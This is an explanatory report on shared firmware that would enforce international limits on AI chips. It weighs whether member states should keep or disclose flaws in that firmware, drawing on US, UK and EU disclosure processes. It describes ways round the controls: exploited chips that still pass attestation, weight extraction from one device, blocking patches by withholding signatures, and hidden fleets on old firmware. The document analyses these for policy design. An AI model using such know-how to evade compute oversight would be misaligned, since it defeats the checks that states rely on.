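# Hidden flaws and emergency patches in AI enforcement software shared by several states

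## What the shared enforcement software does and what a flaw in it allows

Enforcement software is the firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and the programs that would make AI chips obey rules agreed by several states. AI chips are the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. The same software could also guard a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model. As is common in arms control, a state hesitates to limit its own AI industry unless it can be sure that its competitors have limited theirs. If every participating state ran the same software, each could rely on the machines to enforce the limits even if it did not trust the other governments.

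Software of this kind will contain mistakes, and the members would face two problems when one is found. The state that finds it may keep it secret for later use instead of reporting it. Once the others know, a repair may be urgent, but the members have agreed that no change takes effect until enough of them approve it.

All of this was still a proposal, with no joint system in service, when the fullest account of it appeared in April 2025. That account, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is the first of three reports that ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had set out an early version and reported work on a proof of concept, built from off-the-shelf parts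 for under $5,000 a unit, that was not intended to meet the full security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), gave the end of 2025 as the target for convincing prototypes.

Estimates of how far off a working system is vary with the version. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI work after a manufacturer starts on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one variant in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed, including flexHEG, needed years of research first.

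### The guarantee processor

In the flexHEG design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, much smaller computer called the guarantee processor, whose firmware is the enforcement software. Petrie and colleagues place this processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, encrypt what leaves, and block what breaks a rule. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secret keys inside. In a stricter version, the sensors also trigger a mechanism that permanently disables the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

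One example of a rule is a ceiling on training computation. Developers measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large training run spreads those operations over thousands of chips, and no chip can measure the total on its own. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor log how many operations every chip in the job has performed, and send that log ahead of any data it passes on. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher figure so that the same work isn't counted twice. When the total reaches the ceiling, the processor blocks further work. Because each processor relies on figures from the others, an error in how one chip counts can spread to the rest along with its data.

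Members could also run the same hardware with enforcement switched off. The guarantee processor would then only sign statements, for example that a model took less than some amount of computation, and the chip's owner would choose whether to show them. If the owner refused, the other members would have to respond politically.

### How new firmware reaches a chip

Both the rules and the code will need to change over time, so the devices must accept new firmware but reject forgeries. Consumer devices already do this with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each firmware file with a private key that only it holds, and the device uses a stored public key to check the signature before loading the file. With a single key, however, one party can change the rules for everyone. FlexHEG devices would instead require a k-of-n signature, so an update would be valid once k of n named parties, called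 approvers, had signed it. Each approver is a member or a bloc of members.

Petrie and Aarne publish the check as short pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-plain language. Its inputs are the firmware file, the signatures that came with it, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. The device first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then works through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who is not on the list, and any it has already counted, so that no state counts twice. For the rest, it uses the signer's public key to test whether the signature fits the hash. If it does, the device adds the signer to the set of valid signers. It accepts the file as soon as the set holds k names, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

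If an update needs signatures from k of n approvers, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it. With five approvers and k set to four, any four can pass an update and any two can block one by not signing. The check confirms that four parties approved this exact file but doesn't examine what the firmware does, so a file containing mistakes can pass. An update may also change the list of signers or how the device counts them, so one bad update could determine who controls all later ones.

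Even a valid update has no effect if the chip's owner doesn't install it. Petrie and Aarne address this with operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that a chip needs to keep running at full speed. Each licence would specify a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor, which has its own secure clock or counter, would halt the chip if the last licence were too old or the installed firmware were below the minimum version. Licences can be delivered by any route, including by hand, so the method works for chips with no internet connection. Petrie and colleagues add that an expiring permission is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block an order to stop.

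An operator who prefers the old version of the software can ignore a new one until its licence expires, so three-month licences allow a delay of up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but put a heavier burden on everyone who runs chips honestly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third of the reports, describes a similar scheme in which the firmware itself expires, perhaps after one month for the first versions, when engineers are still finding bugs, and after longer once the code has settled.

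On expiry the device goes into lockdown, meaning it stops working or falls back to a restricted minimum version. The fallback protects owners against approvers who abuse their power. But because the members promise never to revoke the minimum version, they cannot force a correction to it, and a mistake in it would remain until each user agreed to remove it.

Rollback protection prevents a device from returning to an older software version. The device keeps a version number in secure memory and loads only firmware with a higher one. Without this safeguard, an owner could install a patch, show the other members that it was in place, and then go back to the flawed version. But if a hurried patch turns out to be faulty, rollback protection also prevents operators from simply reinstalling the previous version. The approvers would have to sign the old code again under a new, higher number.

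Remote attestation gives others cryptographic proof of which software a device is running. In current systems, a secret key inside the hardware signs a record of the software the device loaded at startup. A remote inspector checks the signature against a table of known device keys and compares the record with the version the members approved. The chip manufacturer usually supplies that table, but for a multilateral system Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own, so that outsiders can compare them. Together with rollback protection, attestation would show which chips have installed a patch, but only for chips that respond. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit, and run them on old firmware in a secret data centre.

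### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in the software that lets someone break its rules. The mistake may be in the code, so that the program does something its developers never meant, or in the rule itself, so that code running as written passes a forbidden workload as a permitted one. Petrie and Aarne list both among the attacks that a flexHEG system has to withstand, along with physical tampering, planted backdoors, secret changes to how chips connect to each other, and theft of the keys that authorise devices.

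An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it. Disclosure means telling them, privately or in public, and a patch is the update that removes the flaw. Hoarding means keeping a flaw secret to use it later.

Security engineers coined these words for software with a single maintainer, usually a company. The maintainer of shared enforcement software would probably be an international body with staff or observers from the member states, so a member that disclosed a flaw to it would in effect be telling its rivals. Patching would also take longer, because engineers have to write the corrected firmware, k approvers have to sign it, and operators have to install it. Even then, a member that wanted to keep using the exploit could run the flawed version until its current licence expired.

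### What a flaw could give the state that finds it

The most direct use of a flaw is to escape the rules on the finder's own chips. Physical tampering can do the same, but only one device at a time. Opening each enclosure takes time and equipment and may fail, and getting round a licence requirement could mean altering thousands or millions of chips. Exploiting a firmware flaw takes no comparable effort per chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state which found one could develop a way to use it across its entire fleet, and that a government ready to break a treaty openly might assign thousands of specialists to the search. A flaw also suits a government that wants to cheat secretly. Petrie and Aarne expect companies that cheat on domestic regulation to look for or buy firmware vulnerabilities that let them deny intent, and a state would have the same reason to prefer them.

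A member that can evade the rules benefits more if the others do not notice, and false attestation can keep them from noticing. Attestation identifies the software a chip has loaded but does not test whether it works. Suppose that every member has installed version 12, which contains a flaw. A chip whose owner is exploiting the flaw loaded the same file as every other chip, so it can produce the same valid proof. The inspector correctly learns that the approved version is running, but not whether an exploit has stopped it from doing its job. A deeper flaw that exposed the hardware key would let the finder sign any record. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because whoever extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, and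 Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that researchers sometimes find serious holes in the secure environments of current processors that can be exploited without physical access.

Under a flexHEG agreement, a developer could encrypt a model so that only approved devices could open it. Other states could then run the model without being able to copy its weights or remove its safeguards. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device. A later patch stops further copying but cannot recover a copy already taken, so someone who kept such a flaw secret could benefit from using it just once.

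The finder might also be able to sabotage other members' chips. The flaw might let it disable them with a false stop signal or introduce subtle errors that spoil the other side's work, as in the Stuxnet operation against Iranian centrifuges. Petrie and Aarne count both forms of sabotage among the risks of the system. However, the finder would need a way to reach machines it does not control, and there are few ways to reach chips that are cut off from the internet.

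The indirect way needs no access. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that has found a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign any further updates. The other members' firmware expires and their chips lock down, while the approver's keep running. This works only if one refusal is enough to block an update, as in the simplest version they set out, where all approvers must sign. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware. This keeps the other members' chips running, but on the version that still contains the flaw.

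### How the case differs from ordinary software

Governments find flaws in commercial software and keep them secret, and most thinking about when they should do so is based on that experience. Shared enforcement software differs from commercial software in two ways.

Every member would run the same enforcement software, unless blocs deliberately built redundant components of their own. The designers want it fully open source so that every member can check it for backdoors, which also lets every member's specialists search it for flaws. A flaw that one state finds is in its own chips and its rivals' chips, and any of them may find it next. States also share many commercial products, but they use different mixtures and versions, and a government that knows of a flaw can often quietly protect its own systems while leaving others exposed. Under the signing rule, even a member's own devices will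 reject a patch that lacks k signatures, so a state that discovers a flaw and fears the theft of its weights can protect them through the software only by asking the other approvers to sign.

A state that finds a flaw in the enforcement software also relies on that software to restrain its rivals. If it keeps the flaw secret, a rival could use the same flaw to exceed the agreed ceiling, a risk that does not arise with a flaw in an office program, and the finder cannot tell whether one already has. But the finder gains an advantage if it is the only state able to escape the limits. Aarne and Petrie observe that under automatically enforced rules the other members could not respond at once even if they detected the cheating, because their own chips would stay restricted until they too found a way to remove the restrictions. They also consider a cheating state that withholds its signature, which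 would prevent anyone from changing the rules. They think the mere possibility of falling so far behind could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

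## The case for letting each state decide which flaws to keep

Governments that keep flaws in commercial software secret publicly defend the practice. Their position, usually called retention, is that each government should review the flaws it finds one at a time, disclose most of them, and keep the few whose value to national security outweighs the danger of leaving them open. The officials and specialists who made this argument were writing about ordinary software, so applying it to AI enforcement software extends their reasoning to a case they did not discuss.

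### Why governments keep some flaws

Rob Joyce was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the United States published its rules in November 2017. He described the flaws worth keeping as tools against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). A competent foreign intelligence service encrypts its messages and patches its machines, so an agency that uses only publicly known flaws will rarely get in.

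Ian Levy made the British case a year later. He was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that protects British networks. Tech Monitor quoted him calling it "naive" to disclose every flaw found. He wrote that the default was to tell the vendor, unless there was an overriding intelligence reason not to or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe.

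Levy also disagreed with critics who wanted to separate the defenders from the spies, and ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* quotes his argument at more length. He said the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, and the NCSC would then be much less likely to see them or have a say in how they were handled. A process that permits some secrecy keeps the NCSC involved in those decisions.

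Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who went on to run a security company, and Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, criticized the American process in 2016 for giving too little weight to intelligence work. They argued that agencies need a steady supply of unknown flaws, and that the review tends to miss some of the damage done by disclosing a flaw an agency has already used. The agency loses a future tool, and the target can also study the patch, search its old records for traces of the same technique, and discover which of its systems the agency entered.

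A state that gives up its hidden flaws also has no assurance of getting anything in return, because no state can check whether another has given up its own. Tom Kellermann, of the security company Carbon Black, told SecurityWeek for *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* that international norms matter, but that governments can establish them only once their adversaries stop intruding on Western networks.

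### The American process, step by step

The United States set up its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010, and for several years almost nobody outside government knew how it worked. The White House coordinator Michael Daniel described it publicly in April 2014, after press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The government denied those reports. The charter of November 2017 replaced the 2010 rules and is the fullest public account of the process.

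A case starts when a government agency finds a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency sends the executive secretariat, a role the NSA fills, a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. Poorly configured systems and misused features do not count as flaws. If the flaw is in equipment or cryptography that the NSA has certified for government use, the agency reports it to the NSA, which submits the case itself.

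The secretariat has one business day to notify the other participants. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. An agency that objects has seven business days to discuss the matter with the submitting agency. If they cannot settle it, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

The board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency, and has ten members: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense. The board looks for consensus and votes if it finds none. An agency that loses the vote may appeal to the National Security Council.

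The charter starts from a presumption of disclosure, which only a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw can defeat. The board weighs four groups of considerations:

- the defensive side, covering how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would actually install a patch
- the operational side, covering the flaw's value for intelligence, military or police work, and whether other means would do the same job
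- the risk to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge came out
- the same risk to its relations with other countries

The board also has options short of full disclosure. It can pass on protective advice without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, or warn allied governments through classified channels. If it decides to disclose, the vendor should hear about the flaw within seven business days where possible. If it decides to restrict, it must review the case every year until the flaw is disclosed or becomes public.

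Agreements with foreign partners and sensitive operations can exempt a flaw from the board's review, and the details are in a classified annex. The agency that holds an exempt flaw reports it to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many exempt flaws each agency holds.

### What the published numbers show

The official figures are limited. *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years. Those ten are the best public evidence that the yearly review of earlier cases has some effect. The intelligence agencies do not collect figures on how many of the 39 flaws the vendors later patched.

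The public appendix omits the number of flaws kept, so nobody outside government can work out a disclosure rate. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that Congress receives a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number excluded from review. The law also calls for public appendices going back to 2018, but by early 2025 only the one for 2023 had appeared.

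The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had passed through its internal review and that affected products made or used in the United States. Defenders of retention can fairly cite this as a sign that keeping flaws is the exception. But the figure doesn't measure severity, and the flaws an agency most wants to keep are likely to be among the most powerful.

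### The British version and its relatives

In November 2018, Britain published its own process for deciding which flaws to keep. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from IPCO, the surveillance watchdog, describes three bodies. A technical panel drawn from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw. An Equity Board, which brings in other departments as needed and usually has a chair from the NCSC, takes the harder cases. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process works and can hear cases the board refers to it. In exceptional cases the chief executive can escalate to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary.

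The British reviewers ask much the same questions as the Americans, covering whether there is a workable way to fix the flaw, how useful it is for intelligence, and what damage could follow if somebody else found and used it. They keep a flaw only for "a clear and overriding national security benefit", in the words of IPCO's *The Equities Process*, and review each decision within twelve months.

The larger difference is who runs the process. SecurityWeek noted that the NSA, whose main work is foreign intelligence, provides the American secretariat, while in Britain the head of the defensive agency, the NCSC, has the final word in most cases. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which weakens the contrast. Britain does have an outside inspector, the Commissioner, whose oversight began informally at GCHQ's request and has had a statutory basis since December 2022. On early visits in 2019, IPCO found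 that decisions on individual flaws were careful and based on evidence, but questioned how fully GCHQ was assessing the flaws' combined risk over time.

Other allies follow the same pattern. The *Responsible release principles* of ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, promise continuing review of every retained flaw and give an independent inspector-general access to all the decisions. Canada's signals agency, CSE, bases each decision "exclusively" on what best protects Canada and Canadians. None of these countries gives another state a seat in the review or a right to know that it took place.

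There is some sign that this kind of discretion can favour defence. In 2019 GCHQ told Microsoft about a powerful flaw in its software. Writing in Lawfare, Nicholas Weaver considered whether GCHQ had reported the flaw as soon as it found it, used it until an opponent captured it, or caught someone else using it. He thought all three explanations would reflect well on the agency's internal process, but wanted GCHQ to say which was true, because only the first would show a process that defers strongly to defence.

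### "Nobody but us"

These reviews are based on a test that American officials call NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". A flaw passes if only the finder's own side could realistically exploit it, because doing so takes computing power, mathematics, access or secret knowledge that others lack. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that would take acres of supercomputers to exploit, and said the agency had no legal or ethical duty to fix such a flaw. If the test holds, keeping the flaw does the public very little harm.

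The weak point of letting each state decide is the forecast that nobody else will find or steal the flaw. Such forecasts have sometimes failed badly. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, used exploits stolen from the NSA. AI is making the forecast harder. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel argue that the American process for keeping flaws must change because AI is leading to the discovery of so many new ones. Daniel was the official who explained that process to the public in 2014. They also recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted the vendor to be told.

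Two months earlier, Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expected defenders to struggle to patch tens of thousands of flaws found by AI. He says the ability to find them, which once took a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer, is now widely available. He puts the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack at three hours, down from ten months five years earlier, while organisations take an average of 243 days to patch.

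These figures weaken the case for keeping a flaw, because more finders make it less likely to stay exclusive. But they also strengthen Levy's second ground for silence, because a disclosed flaw now does harm almost at once if users are slow to patch.

### Why a member might keep a flaw in enforcement software

A member with no intention of cheating could still have reasons to keep quiet.

A member might want to check whether the others are complying. Remote attestation can't establish this, since an exploited chip can still pass it, but a hidden way into a rival's guarantee processor might let the member see what the chip is really doing. Arms control has long accepted something similar. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences let each side check the other with its own satellites and forbade interference with them. But satellites observe from outside, while a state that breaks into a rival's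 enforcement hardware to read it could usually disable it too, and the rival couldn't know which was intended. The member would also need a way to reach the rival's machines.

A member might instead keep quiet about a flaw to catch a cheat. If it suspects that a rival is already using the flaw, reporting the flaw would warn the rival to stop and hide the evidence. Keeping quiet gives the member time to work out what traces the exploit leaves and where to look for them.

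Insurance is the more persuasive reason to let states keep flaws. If a rival broke out of the limits, a member with a working exploit could lift the restrictions on its own machines the same day, without the delay that Aarne and Petrie worry about. The exploit would also protect it if other approvers tried to lock down its chips by refusing to renew the firmware. If states stay out of such an agreement because they fear being trapped, a private way out might persuade some of them to join.

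A hidden flaw has serious defects as insurance, though. A routine update may remove it by accident, and the holder can't ask for it back. To be sure the exploit works, the holder has to test it on real chips, and those tests are violations that others might detect. Other states also can't tell whether the holder is keeping the flaw for emergencies or to surprise them. Members could instead write the protection into the agreement, with firmware that relaxes the limits once an agreed number of them declare a breach. Unlike a hidden flaw, which protects one state, an open clause would reassure all of them, although the cheating state and its friends could try to obstruct the declaration.

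Levy's second ground is also stronger here than in his own field, where a vendor that receives a bug report is not normally an adversary of the person who sends it. Here the recipients would include the finder's rivals, and any of them could use the flaw until the approvers had signed a patch and the old licences had expired. Publishing the corrected code also helps attackers. Healey cites Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model turned known vulnerabilities into eight distinct exploits within hours for well under $20,000.

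### The charter's questions, asked of shared enforcement software

An honest member could apply the American criteria to a flaw in the enforcement software. Several criteria would favor the opposite decision from the one they usually favor for commercial software, and others would matter much more.

| Question for the board | Commercial software | Enforcement software |
|---|---|---|
| What access does an attacker need? | Needing physical possession makes a flaw less urgent, which favours keeping | Each rival owns its chips, so such a flaw is fully usable; favours disclosure |
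| Can we protect ourselves without disclosing? | Often, by changing settings or warning our own agencies; favours keeping | Our chips reject unsigned fixes, and the danger is on rivals' chips; favours disclosure |
| Who uses the product? | Heavy use by foreign targets favours keeping | Every member uses it, the finder included; favours disclosure |
| What is the flaw worth to us? | Entry into foreign systems | Mostly escape from our own limits, which we have promised not to want |
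| Will users install a patch? | Many are slow, which can favour keeping | Expiring licences force the change, but only after enough approvers sign |
| What if others learn that we kept it? | Embarrassment, strained relations | Possible collapse of the agreement |
| Would disclosure reveal sources or past operations? | Sometimes; favours keeping | Also sometimes; no change |

In an office, a flaw that works only for someone who already controls the machine is a minor problem, since that person is usually its legitimate owner. Enforcement software exists to restrain the owner, so a flaw that only the owner can use is the kind the agreement most needs to fix. A reviewer who applied a commercial scale for rating flaws would rate it as safe to keep.

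A state that finds a flaw also cannot protect itself by quietly patching its own machines, the usual remedy in commercial software, because that would not stop a rival from using the flaw to free its chips from the controls.

A flaw's operational value to a member state depends on what that state intends. A state that means to comply gains only the doubtful benefits of monitoring and insurance, while one that means to cheat gains a great deal. Both have an interest in giving the same reasons for keeping the flaw, and if each government reviews its flaws in secret, the other members cannot tell which states mean to cheat.

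The NOBUS test is also harder to pass. The states worth binding with such an agreement have large supplies of chips and strong technical agencies, so when one of them finds a flaw, the others have much the same means of searching for it. If the code is open source, they will also be searching the same text. The most likely exception is a flaw that depends on something only one state has, such as a secret planted during manufacture. The state that makes the chips would be best placed to hold such a flaw, and the other states would have the most reason to fear it.

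One strong argument for keeping flaws in shared software still holds, which is that other members may not reciprocate disclosure. A member that discloses a flaw also takes it away from any rival that has found it, a benefit that a state's own review of commercial software rarely brings so directly. But a rival holding a different flaw loses nothing, while the discloser has given up its own. A member that suspects the others of keeping several flaws each can reasonably doubt that reporting its one will make it safer.

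Copying the national processes would also copy their exemptions. SecurityWeek reported that the American and British processes each exclude flaws shared by the other country. If a joint arrangement did the same, allied members could share flaws in the enforcement software without either government's board considering whether to report them. The British Commissioner's question to GCHQ about combined risk would then apply to the whole membership. Five members might each keep one flaw after a careful review, and all five could then escape the rules, although no board had decided that the agreement should fail.

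## The case for a duty to disclose to a joint body

Under a duty to disclose, a member that finds a flaw must report it to a body that all members run jointly, even if its own agencies would rather not. Advocates of disclosure, like defenders of retention, were writing about ordinary software, and most wanted governments to report flaws to the company that makes it. No treaty yet requires a state to do even that, so the evidence comes from one famous failure of secrecy, a voluntary norm, and several recent national and European reporting rules.

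### What the advocates say

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, made the central argument in The Atlantic in 2014. Everybody uses the same software, so an agency that keeps a flaw for use against an adversary also leaves its own country's machines open to attack.

Microsoft has gone further and asked for a binding rule. In May 2017 its chief legal officer, Brad Smith, wrote *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, which compares the theft of a government exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Smith wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would oblige governments to "report vulnerabilities to vendors, rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them". Microsoft had its own reasons to ask for this, since the flaw that had just caused so much damage was in its code and the convention would have given it the agencies'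 findings free of charge.

AI has since made the argument more urgent. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, notes that China, like the United States, now has AI that finds flaws. She argues that disclosure must become "a coordinated national and international resilience effort" (abstract reposted in Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*).

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

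EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. It let an attacker run code on a remote machine without a password or any mistake by the user. The Washington Post reported in May 2017, citing former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some of those officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the intelligence it brought in was too good to give up.

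In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and selling hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group put EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, online for anyone to download.

On 12 May somebody used EternalBlue to launch WannaCry, a program that copied itself between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Within days it had locked more than 200,000 computers (Fortune, 2017). In England the attack disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. According to International Business Times' *WannaCrypt Ransomware Windows Patch*, a 22-year-old researcher stopped the spread when he found a web domain that worked as a kill switch. The American and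 British governments blamed North Korea. In June attackers used EternalBlue again, along with other methods, in NotPetya, which the American government attributed to the Russian military. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw 59 days before WannaCry, and defenders of retention can point out that the victims had not installed the patch. But the agency warned Microsoft only after losing control of the exploit, so users had two months to install a patch when they might have had five years. Microsoft also noted that flaws held by the CIA had appeared on WikiLeaks the same year, which meant that two of the best-protected agencies in the world had lost parts of their collections within months of each other.

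The slow patching is the part of this story that applies least to enforcement software, because expiring licences would force chips onto the new version. But the theft applies fully, because someone who stole a working exploit for the guarantee processor could give it to every chip owner who wanted to escape the rules, including owners in the state that had kept the exploit secret.

### The UN norm

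Governments have already agreed in principle that flaws should be reported. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, "States should encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

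The norms are voluntary, and a government can encourage researchers to report flaws while its own agencies keep secret the flaws they find. The American and British equities processes are compatible with the text, and so is the much more restrictive Chinese rule. A treaty on enforcement software could cite the norm as common ground, but the treaty itself would have to create the obligation to disclose.

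### The European duty to report

The closest thing to a working multinational duty is in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an attack on its product through a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that the attack has occurred.

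The report goes at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which runs the online platform, and to the national incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the company has its main establishment. That team must then pass the report without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

It may hold the report back only on limited grounds, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) spells out. The danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and ordinary restrictions on handling must be insufficient. In addition, one of these must be true:

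- the manufacturer expects to have a fix within 72 hours
- the report contains enough detail for someone to build an exploit from it
- the team can give the others enough partial information to protect themselves
- the team is already acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure

A team may also withhold a report from a particular counterpart if an intrusion or poor security there casts doubt on the counterpart's ability to keep it secret. The team must tell ENISA immediately that it is delaying, why, and until when.

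The law has a wider exception for "particularly exceptional circumstances". According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, a manufacturer can indicate that sharing the details would harm the "essential interests" of the member state that received them. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, what kind of product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit, and that security grounds were raised. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the national team share the rest, but cannot order the team to do so. Even EU states, which trust each other enough to share a market and a parliament, kept a way to withhold details of a flaw from their common agency.

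So far, the evidence is more about how the platform works than about its results. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, describes an English-only platform that can't connect to companies' own systems or yet accept voluntary reports. Its 72-hour counter runs from the early warning instead of from discovery, so a company that reports promptly may look overdue when it isn't. ENISA had upgraded the platform to version 1.3 by 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page. ENISA's first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start of reporting, so it is too early to know whether companies comply or whether patches arrive sooner.

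The European duty has two large gaps as a remedy for hoarding. It binds manufacturers but not the agencies that collect flaws. It also covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* confirms that a zero-day with no sign of malicious use triggers no report. Copying the European definition of active exploitation would make matters worse for AI chips. ENISA defines it as a malicious actor's use of a flaw "without permission of the system owner". A state that frees its own chips from the agreed limits is the system owner, so by that definition it would have nothing to report.

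### When the recipient also attacks

In 2023 more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule while the EU was still drafting it. They feared that dozens of government bodies would receive details of unpatched flaws, that intelligence services could use them, and that the collected details would attract thieves. The final law partly addressed these concerns by allowing delay, but any duty to disclose carries a similar risk, because a government that learns of a flaw can use it until the patch arrives.

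Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule also bars people from giving unpublished details of a flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, traced routes by which the reports reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that hacks foreign targets. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that a rise in the use of zero-days by groups in China probably reflected the rule's first full year. A one-year rise could have other causes, and outsiders can't see which reports the ministry passed on.

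In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging program used worldwide, and reported it to the program's maintainers, as is customary. China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

A rule like this affects sharing in other countries too. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company, said that the programme's partners were notified on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July, a day before the patches came out, and blamed three groups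 based in China. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details.

The suspicion rests mainly on timing, and capable attackers might have worked out the attack independently after a researcher demonstrated it at a contest in Berlin in May. Microsoft still stopped sending sample exploit code in August to partners in countries, including China, whose laws require them to report flaws to their governments. A joint body would face a harder version of this problem, because it could not exclude the states it suspects without ending the arrangement.

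### Gold Eagle and its critics

The United States now has its own central intake for flaws found by AI, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026 under an executive order of 2 June. It is meant to gather findings from government and industry, check them, remove duplicates and direct repairs to where they matter most. Reporting is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how Gold Eagle feeds into VINCE, the existing disclosure system of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

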